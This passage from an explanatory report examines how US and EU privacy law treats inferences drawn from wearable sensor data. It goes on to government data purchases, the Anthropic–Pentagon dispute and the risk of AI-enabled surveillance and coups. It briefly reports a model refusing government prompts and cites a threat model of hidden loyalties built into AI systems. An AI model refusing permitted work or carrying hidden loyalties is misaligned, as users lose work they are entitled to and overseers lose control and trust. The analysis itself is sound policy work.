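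She can ask the company to correct or delete the flag, and she can withdraw her consent. Correcting it is awkward because a score of 70% may be exactly what the model calculated, even if she has never been depressed, and there may be no true percentage to replace it with. She could still attach her doctor's assessment or challenge the use of the score.

None of these rights helps with an inference nobody has made yet. If the company keeps only her embedding, her request for inferences will return nothing about depression. The company could still calculate the flag the next day, so deleting the embedding protects her better.

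The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone, such as refusing a loan. In 2023 the Court ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning should apply to a watch maker that sold depression scores to insurers, even if the insurers made the final decision. Because these scores are health data, the watch maker would also need explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

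A phone company refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. In February 2025 the Court ruled that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system had actually used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If a company claims that the details are a trade secret, a court or regulator has to weigh that claim against the person's right to know.

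The EU's Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, gives owners of connected products a right to the data those products generate. They can also have it sent to another company, such as the maker of a rival health app. But the act excludes information that a company derives from the data with complex proprietary algorithms. The wearer can therefore use the Data Act to get her heart-rate record, but she has to use the GDPR to get the flag that the company derived from it.

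### When a recording counts as anonymous

Privacy laws generally stop applying once data is anonymous, but they define "anonymous" differently. HIPAA's simplest method of de-identifying data is to remove 18 kinds of identifiers, such as names, full-face photographs and most dates. The list includes biometric identifiers and unique characteristics but doesn't mention heartbeats or gait, so it is unclear whether a distinctive pulse recording must be removed.

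The test under Washington's act is whether anyone could reasonably use the data to infer information about an identifiable consumer, or link it to that person or their device. The company must also publicly promise not to re-identify anyone and bind recipients to the same rules. The test under the GDPR is whether someone could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and technology involved.

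Whether sensor data counts as personal data can depend on who holds it. In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that data without names is not always personal data for a recipient who can't realistically identify anyone. A set of wrist recordings could therefore be personal data for an employer that holds named recordings of the same people, but anonymous for a university that has none. As matching methods improve, the university's copy could become personal data too.

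European data protection authorities advised in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant, so a company can't assume that training has made the data anonymous.

### Emotion, categories and manipulation in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates what an AI system does, and it applies alongside the GDPR. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that infers people's emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines biometric data as data about the body or behaviour that results from technical processing, a definition that fits a watch's heart-rate signals.

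Emotion recognition is legal outside workplaces and schools, but the act classes it as high-risk. That classification brings duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight, which apply from December 2027. Since August 2026, organizations that use emotion recognition have generally had to tell the people exposed to it.

Depression is an illness rather than an emotion, so a watch maker could argue that its depression flag falls outside these rules. The act's preamble lists sadness among the emotions and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 treat a system that detects depression or burnout at work as emotion recognition. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Court of Justice hasn't settled the point.

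The act also bans using biometric data to sort individuals by characteristics such as race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation. Health isn't on the act's list, so this ban doesn't cover the flag.

The act's ban on manipulation could apply to how a company uses an inference. The act prohibits techniques that seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed choice, and the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans require significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it. A casino app that used an inference to target people with severe long-term depression might break the law. A shop that used one to sell them an unnecessary $30 supplement on a bad morning probably wouldn't, even if it made millions from such sales. Tiredness and passing low mood also aren't among the listed vulnerabilities.

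### What became of the Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The part on AI is now law, and the law firm Cooley identifies it as Regulation 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed most high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to the trade association Leaseurope. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the regulation created new prohibitions and made it easier to use sensitive data to look for bias. The workplace ban on emotion recognition still applies.

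The part on personal data is not law. The Commission wanted to change the definition of personal data so that information would not necessarily count just because someone could identify a person from it. A data broker holding watch recordings without names attached might then have calculated depression flags without having to comply with the GDPR. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who supervises data protection in the EU's institutions, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

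The member states rejected it. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that their position of October 2026 keeps the existing definition and clarifies the rules on data without names. The position would also allow some use of sensitive data to train AI, with safeguards, which is why Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, says it weakens data protection.

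The European Parliament still has to agree on its own position before final negotiations can begin. According to *Digital Omnibus*, a December 2026 article from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, Parliament's talks have paused because of a split within its largest political group. Until those negotiations produce an agreement, the GDPR applies as it stands.

### Should the law regulate inferences at all?

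A law that protected only raw data would miss much of what harms people, because an insurer could buy the inference that someone is probably depressed without seeing their heart rate data. People can't sensibly consent to inferences they don't know are possible, and a company can make new ones years after recording the data. False inferences, which would be common with a model like SensorFM, also need regulation, because they can raise a person's insurance premium as much as true ones.

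Medical research provides the most serious argument against requiring new consent for each inference. If UK Biobank had needed new consent for every disease that researchers wanted to detect, many volunteers would have died or stopped responding before the Parkinson's work began. Requiring consent can also distort results. If depressed people refuse more often, a model trained on those who agree may work badly for the patients who need it most. In response to the FTC's rule, some organizations warned that unclear standards for anonymous data could discourage public health research.

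Washington's law exempts public or peer-reviewed research in the public interest if an ethics board or similar body oversees it. The GDPR has an exception for scientific research, but it depends partly on national laws, which makes studies across several countries harder. Neither exception clearly covers a company that uses the same recordings for a study and a product. That uncertainty is reasonable, since people who wear Google's devices may feel differently about the two uses.

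Critics also object that broad rules would cover trivial inferences. Companies told the FTC that its definitions could turn sellers of tennis shoes, shampoo or vitamins into health businesses, and that people would start ignoring notices if they received too many. According to the National Law Review, Ferguson has a related concern that officials' lists of "sensitive" data can be arbitrary or political. Washington's solution is to regulate based on how a company uses the information. A shop can record that someone bought vitamins, but needs permission to label that person as ill. This distinction is sensible but harder to enforce, because an outsider can see the purchase but not the label.

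Compliance costs small firms more per customer. If consent forms and a deletion system cost $50,000 to prepare, a company with 5,000 customers spends $10 on each, while a company with five million spends one cent. Washington gave small businesses three extra months to comply but imposed the same duties. The Data Act exempts most small manufacturers from its rules on sharing product data. The Commission claims that the whole Digital Omnibus would save €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). But a small company can leak an inference that a customer is depressed as easily as a large one can, so it makes more sense to simplify the paperwork than to exempt small firms from asking permission.

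The best compromise is to let researchers make inferences under independent oversight and to strictly limit who may use them to make decisions about a person. This would let a university study depression with watch data but stop an employer from getting the participants' names.

### The same flag in an employer's hands

Suppose the wearer is a nurse and her hospital obtains the flag. In Seattle, her legal protection depends on how the hospital got it. If she bought the watch herself, the maker needs her signed authorization to sell the flag to anyone, including her employer. If the hospital issued the watch for a staff programme, the My Health My Data Act probably doesn't protect her, because its definition of a consumer excludes people acting in an employment context. HIPAA wouldn't protect her either, even though her employer is a hospital, because it excludes employment records.

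Another federal law, the Americans with Disabilities Act, then matters more. It limits employers with at least 15 staff to medical examinations that are job-related and necessary for the business, though it allows voluntary health programmes. An algorithm that looks for depression probably counts as a medical examination. The act also protects people whom an employer wrongly regards as disabled, so the hospital could be liable if it dismissed the nurse because the algorithm wrongly flagged her. But she would need to find out why she lost her job. In California, the state's privacy law would help, because since 2023 it has given employees of covered businesses the same right as customers to see their data.

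In Berlin, the AI Act would probably prohibit the hospital from running the system. Under the Commission's guidelines, the medical exception is narrow and doesn't cover general monitoring of stress at work. The hospital might instead claim to measure only fatigue, which the act doesn't treat as an emotion. The manufacturer's description of its score could matter here, even though such scores are poor evidence of mood. But if managers used the "fatigue" score to decide who was coping emotionally, the prohibition should still apply.

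The GDPR would still apply to a fatigue score. The nurse's consent would rarely be valid, because employees often can't freely refuse their employer, so the hospital would need another legal basis, such as a duty under employment or occupational health law. Because the hospital owns the watch, it could be the "user" with a right to the watch's data under the Data Act, but it could receive the nurse's recordings only if the GDPR also allowed it.

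The right of access is especially useful to employees, who often can't see how software has judged them. Turki (2026) notes in *Digitaler Omnibus* that Uber drivers have used it to defend their rights at work. Turki also reports that a European Trade Union Institute study found the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would weaken employees' data rights.

The table shows how each law applied in December 2026. Exceptions for police and security agencies come in the next section.

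| Law | Raw watch data | "Probably depressed" | What the wearer can do | If her employer has the flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Usually not covered | Usually not covered | Nothing against the watch maker | Excludes employment records |
| FTC Act and breach rule | Covers broken promises and unauthorized sharing | Same, but the FTC's power over the inference alone is disputed | Receive notice of a breach | Little direct help |
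| Washington My Health My Data Act | Covered | Covered | See and delete, but not correct | Excludes people acting as employees |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Covered | Covered | See and correct; deletion is uncertain | Same rights |
| Illinois biometric law and state neural-data laws | Generally not covered | Generally not covered | Nothing | No change |
| Americans with Disabilities Act | Not a privacy law | Not a privacy law | Nothing against the watch maker | Limits medical tests and bans discrimination |
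| GDPR | Covered, usually as health data | Covered as health data | See, contest and delete, with exceptions | Consent is rarely valid |
| EU AI Act | Depends on the use | High-risk duties from December 2027 if it counts as emotion recognition | Receive notice of emotion recognition | Probably banned |
| EU Data Act | Right to obtain it | Generally excluded | Get the recordings or send them elsewhere | Employer may be the "user" if it owns the watch |

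## Government access and the concentration of power

US agencies can buy location records that they would need a warrant to demand from a phone company. Apps and data brokers sell these records in the same market that supplies insurers. Avril Haines, who then oversaw the US intelligence agencies as director of national intelligence, set up an expert panel on the practice because so much personal data had come up for sale, according to her office's *DNI Haines Statement on Declassified Report on Commercially Available Information* (2023).

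The panel finished its report in January 2022, and ODNI released part of it in June 2023. The Washington Times (2023) reported that the panel found the market covered nearly everyone, with data from phones, cars and connected devices that agencies could once get only by targeting a particular person. The agencies were buying more of this data but didn't know how much they had or what they were doing with it, according to EPIC's *ODNI Releases Partially Declassified Report on Data Purchases* (2023). The panel warned that even with proper controls, the purchases could extend the government's view into private lives "to levels that may exceed our constitutional traditions" (quoted by CBS News).

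ODNI (2024) later acknowledged that records that seem harmless individually can raise serious privacy concerns when an agency combines and analyses them. In rules issued in May 2024, it told agencies to add safeguards for sensitive purchases but did not require warrants. The National Security Agency (NSA) told a senator in December 2023 that it bought some records of Americans' internet traffic, but not location data from phones or cars known to be in the United States. Other agencies do buy phone location data. In 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement paid for software that searches such data by area.

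The House of Representatives passed a bill in April 2024 that would have required a court order for government purchases of personal data, but the Senate let it lapse. Montana restricted such purchases by its own police in 2025. Known purchases mostly involve location and internet records, not pulse or sleep data.

### Why buying can avoid a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches, and for many searches the police need a warrant, which a judge grants only on evidence. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people lose most of this protection for records they hand to a company. It narrowed that rule in 2018 in *Carpenter v. United States*. Investigators had obtained 127 days of Timothy Carpenter's phone locations, about 101 points a day, without a warrant, and the Court ruled that they had needed one. (A GM car running Task A recorded as many points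 in five minutes of driving.)

The phone companies in that case had no choice about handing over the records. Government lawyers have argued that a purchase is different, because the seller is willing and other customers can buy the same data. The 2022 panel found that the intelligence agencies had no common position on what *Carpenter* meant for them. The Supreme Court has not ruled on purchases. A federal statute stops phone companies from voluntarily giving customer records to the government, but it doesn't cover most brokers. A location record can therefore become easier for an agency to get once an app has sold it.

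Privacy laws also make exceptions for security work. The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The GDPR does not cover national security either, and police follow a separate EU directive. Washington's My Health My Data Act does not bind government agencies or contractors who process health data for them. When the FTC restricted sales of sensitive location data by Gravy Analytics, its order still allowed some national security and police uses.

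Some of these exceptions have a good reason, since a suspect who could see and delete a police file would do so. The exceptions also leave some limits in place. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy. But a woman in Seattle who gets the company that made her watch to delete a depression flag may be unable to delete a copy that an agency already holds.

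### What Anthropic and the Pentagon wanted

Purchased data became an issue in a public dispute between Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In July 2025 the department had signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

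The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms let the department use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

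*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gives the company's reasons. Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that the government could lawfully buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive scale". He had also told the department that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, he argued that current models were too unreliable.

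The department maintained that the law and elected leaders should decide how the military uses its tools, and that no supplier should have a veto. Emil Michael, the official who led the talks, said Anthropic had suggested that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. A commander in the middle of an operation would have good reason to object. A company's usage policy also gives power to unelected people.

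According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the department considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. That may be true, but the two sides could still disagree about the analysis of purchased records, because Amodei's objection was that the law allowed it.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a "supply chain risk", or invoke a law that could compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In early March the government formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws.

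The disputed restrictions were only promises. Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts, and it couldn't change or shut down a model once the department had it. If officials had used Claude for mass surveillance, the company would probably have learned of it only from a leak.

### What rivals agreed to

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on the day of Trump's order and added terms on surveillance three days later. Google signed a deal for classified work in April, according to The Information (cited in Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports*, 2026). xAI also has one.

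| Company | Terms on surveillance | Company's means of checking or stopping misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the break | No mass surveillance of Americans | None beyond the contract |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes, but no intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data; NSA excluded | Runs the model on its own terms in the cloud, with its own safeguards and security-cleared staff |
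| Google, as reported | Any lawful government purpose; "not intended" for domestic mass surveillance without human oversight | Must help adjust its safety filters on request and has no veto |

The wording of Google's contract comes from a Reuters report, carried by The Jerusalem Post, that Reuters could not verify. The phrase about human oversight may apply to surveillance as well as weapons, so the contract might allow mass surveillance with human oversight.

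OpenAI's terms name purchased data, and the company is better able to notice a violation than Anthropic was. Boaz Barak, who works on safety there, said the agreement did not permit analysis of bulk location or browsing data from brokers (Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* quotes him and disagrees). Critics focus on the words "intentional" and "deliberate" in the contract's ban on surveillance. EFF, a digital rights group, objects that agencies often rely on data about Americans that they collected incidentally. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* raises the same problem with large datasets. An analyst searching phone location data for a foreign agent could also process the movements of everyone nearby.

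Fortune's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) describes another objection, that the government can change what counts as lawful. OpenAI replies that its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood at signing. The published clauses make this clear only for one directive, which they cite by date.

For *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) obtained a contract document in which the Pentagon sought a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the phrase. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the request shows that the Pentagon wanted a model that would rarely refuse.

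### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, and their rulings point in opposite directions. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and blocked the wider bans. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it. She noted that the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael still wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. Lin also held that the department was free to choose another supplier.

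On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic's lack of remote access doesn't fully resolve this concern, because a model can refuse a request by itself. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though refusing a prompt is very different from sabotage. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was about suppliers who might sabotage a product, and at the hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

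Both decisions can stand because the courts ruled on different laws. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that he expected it to agree.

The Pentagon's technology chief said in September that the department had shifted about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, according to Constantin. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department added xAI's and OpenAI's models to its internal AI service in August. In June a presidential memo required suppliers to get approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the military depends on. If this rule covers safety filters, it could weaken OpenAI's main safeguard.

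Even a complete victory for Anthropic would leave the government free to buy Americans' location records and have another company's model read them.

### The cost of reading a million days

Buying records is of limited use if nobody has time to read them. Suppose an agency has a text log of each person's day that lists places visited, calls, purchases, sleep and hourly heart rate. An analyst who costs $60 an hour needs ten minutes to read one log. A model reads the same log as 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and writes a 200-token summary. The assumed prices are $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written.

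| | Analyst | Model |
|---|---|---|
| One person's day | $10 | $0.006 |
| A million people's day | $10 million | $6,000 |
| A million people for a year | $3.65 billion | $2.19 million |

The analysts would need about 167,000 hours to read each day of records. If each read for seven hours a day, nearly 24,000 would have to be on duty every day, including weekends. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff for a country of 16 million. Even if the model cost ten times as much as assumed, the analysts would still cost more than 160 times as much as the model. These figures exclude the cost of the data and the engineers.

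An AI agent can also follow up on what it reads. If someone's phone goes silent for an evening, an agent with access to the right databases could look up their car and card payments and add the results to their file. Previously, an agency had to limit this work to people it already suspected.

Checking for false alarms still takes some human labour. Suppose the model wrongly flags 1% of the million people each day, and an analyst needs an hour to check each flag. Checking those 10,000 flags would cost $600,000 a day, a hundred times as much as the reading. If the errors were random, 97% of the people would get at least one false flag within a year. An agency could avoid the cost by acting on flags without checking them, but that would be much worse for the people flagged.

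Analysts can also refuse to take part in surveillance, or they can expose it. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed in 2013 that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled the programme illegal, and Congress ended it. An AI model might also refuse an order, but its developer can train it to refuse less often, and it is unlikely to tell the public about the surveillance.

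### From cheap reading to concentrated power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organization Forethought, argue that AI could let a small group seize power because it would no longer need so many people's help. They describe three dangers: leaders could deploy AI systems that are loyal only to them, someone could build a hidden loyalty into a widely used model, or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves. Amodei's essay of January 2026 warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" in democracies. Applied to sensor data, the argument needs five premises:

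1. Rulers depend on many people, who can refuse to cooperate.
2. AI can do enough of those people's work.
3. A small group can direct the AI without effective opposition.
4. Records and inferences let the group find its opponents early.
5. Courts, rivals and the public can't stop it in time.

The 1991 coup in Moscow supports the claim that rulers depend on cooperation. It collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the parliament. Whether AI could replace the people rulers depend on varies by job. The cost example suggests that models can replace most of the people who read files, even with a substantial error rate, since tired analysts also make mistakes. Arresting people still takes police officers, so surveillance is likely to become cheap well before force does.

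The Anthropic dispute is mixed evidence on who can direct the AI. Anthropic's refusal didn't deprive the Pentagon of AI, because three competitors were willing to supply it. But the negotiations became public, OpenAI added limits within days, and a judge ruled against the government. A group that trained its own model in secret would not face public scrutiny, a supplier's limits or a court ruling.

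The error rates matter most when a government uses these systems to find opponents. No study cited so far has measured how well a model detects political disloyalty. Watches barely track stress, and the best model in EgoIntent did poorly at predicting what someone would do in the next few seconds. But a location record can show that a phone was at a meeting, which requires no guess about what anyone thinks.

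Suppose a government wants to find 1,000 organizers among a million people, using a classifier that catches 80% of them and clears 80% of everyone else. It would flag about 200,600 people, of whom 800 (0.4%) are organizers. If phone location records showed that 5,000 people attended a certain rally, including 500 of the organizers, the same classifier would flag 1,300 of the 5,000, and 400 of them (31%) would be organizers. The location data, which the government could have bought, raised the share of organizers in the group being searched from 0.1% to 10%, and the classifier then raised it to 31% among the people flagged.

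Protesters can avoid phone tracking by leaving their phones at home. Wi-Fi identification could in theory still identify them, but nobody has shown that it works from one day to the next or across a city's population.

A government could also choose whom to influence, as a company might select vulnerable customers. SensorFM's best predictions would add little, because a government already has records of who works and who gets benefits. It would learn more from pulse and sleep data about people's health, such as who probably takes antidepressants. Officials could use that information to discredit or threaten a critic.

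### What a crude system did in Xinjiang

Authorities in the Chinese region of Xinjiang have used a policing system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to flag people, many of them Uyghurs and other Muslims. Human Rights Watch examined the system's mobile app in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The system drew on data from checkpoints, cameras, phones, cars and electricity meters. Human Rights Watch had earlier reported the use of devices that collected identifiers from nearby phones and computers over Wi-Fi. Reasons for suspicion included using too much electricity, avoiding the front door and no longer using a smartphone.

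These were mostly simple rules, far less sophisticated than a foundation model. They could hardly have been accurate signs of terrorism, since people have many reasons to use a back door. According to a leaked government bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's term for internment camps, and detained another 706 as criminal suspects.

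An inaccurate system can still be an effective means of control if its operators don't mind punishing the innocent. It may even frighten people more, because they can't tell which behaviour is safe. People also change their behaviour without being punished. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) found that fewer people read terrorism-related Wikipedia articles after Snowden's disclosures.

The Xinjiang case also supports one of the objections to the power-concentration argument. The system increased officials' reach, but it needed a great many of them to enter much of the data by hand, question the people flagged and run the camps.

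### What could limit control

Errors in sensor data protect people from a government only if it has to prove its case in court. Police who must convince a judge will lose if their evidence is a stress score, but police who can detain people without trial can act on that score even if it is wrong.

Courts are slow, though, and can act only on what they know about. It took a leak to expose the NSA's phone records programme, and judges who had seen the emails still disagreed about Anthropic. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Washington appeals court declined in April to suspend the designation during an active military conflict. Judges defer to the government most on national security, where its purchases are also hardest to see.

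Collecting less data protects people better than encryption does, because an agency can't buy a record that doesn't exist. Encryption keeps an agency from reading a message in transit, but the phone company still knows which mast the phone is using, and a company whose app has permission to read someone's location can sell that data.

Rivals are perhaps the best protection, if they have real power of their own. Opposition parties, state governments, newspapers and competing companies can expose or obstruct a small group. The civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) supported Anthropic in court, as did retired military officers and employees of OpenAI and Google. But competition between suppliers can also weaken this protection, as it did when the Pentagon replaced a company that refused. A limit on surveillance would last longer in a law that binds the buyer than in one supplier's contract.

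### Rescue, public health and crime

The same technology can save lives. After the 2015 earthquake in Nepal, rescuers used a NASA-developed radar to find four men under the rubble by detecting their heartbeats. Such sensing through walls would alarm people if it were pointed at their homes, but people trapped under a collapsed building want to be found.

Public health officials often don't need to identify individuals. Radin, Wineinger and colleagues (2020) used resting heart rate and sleep data from about 47,000 Fitbit users in five American states to improve estimates of flu-like illness. A high heart rate is weak evidence that a particular person has flu, but many of the individual errors cancel out across thousands of people. An agency can also publish a state's total without keeping a list of names.

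Wearables can also help solve crimes. In 2015, Richard Dabate told Connecticut police that an intruder had shot his wife, Connie. Her Fitbit recorded movement for about an hour after the time he gave for her death, and a jury convicted him of murder in 2022. The Fitbit evidence depended only on detecting movement, which accelerometers do well.

None of these cases required a government to buy the records of a million people. American law lets police act without a warrant when someone's life is in danger, and investigators can ask a judge for a victim's records. A warrant requirement hinders police more when they have a crime scene and no suspect, because they can't name the person whose records they want. Buying the location of every phone near the scene might give them a lead within hours, along with the movements of everyone who lived there. A judge could instead approve a search limited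 to a few hours and a small area, and make the police justify each name they ask for.
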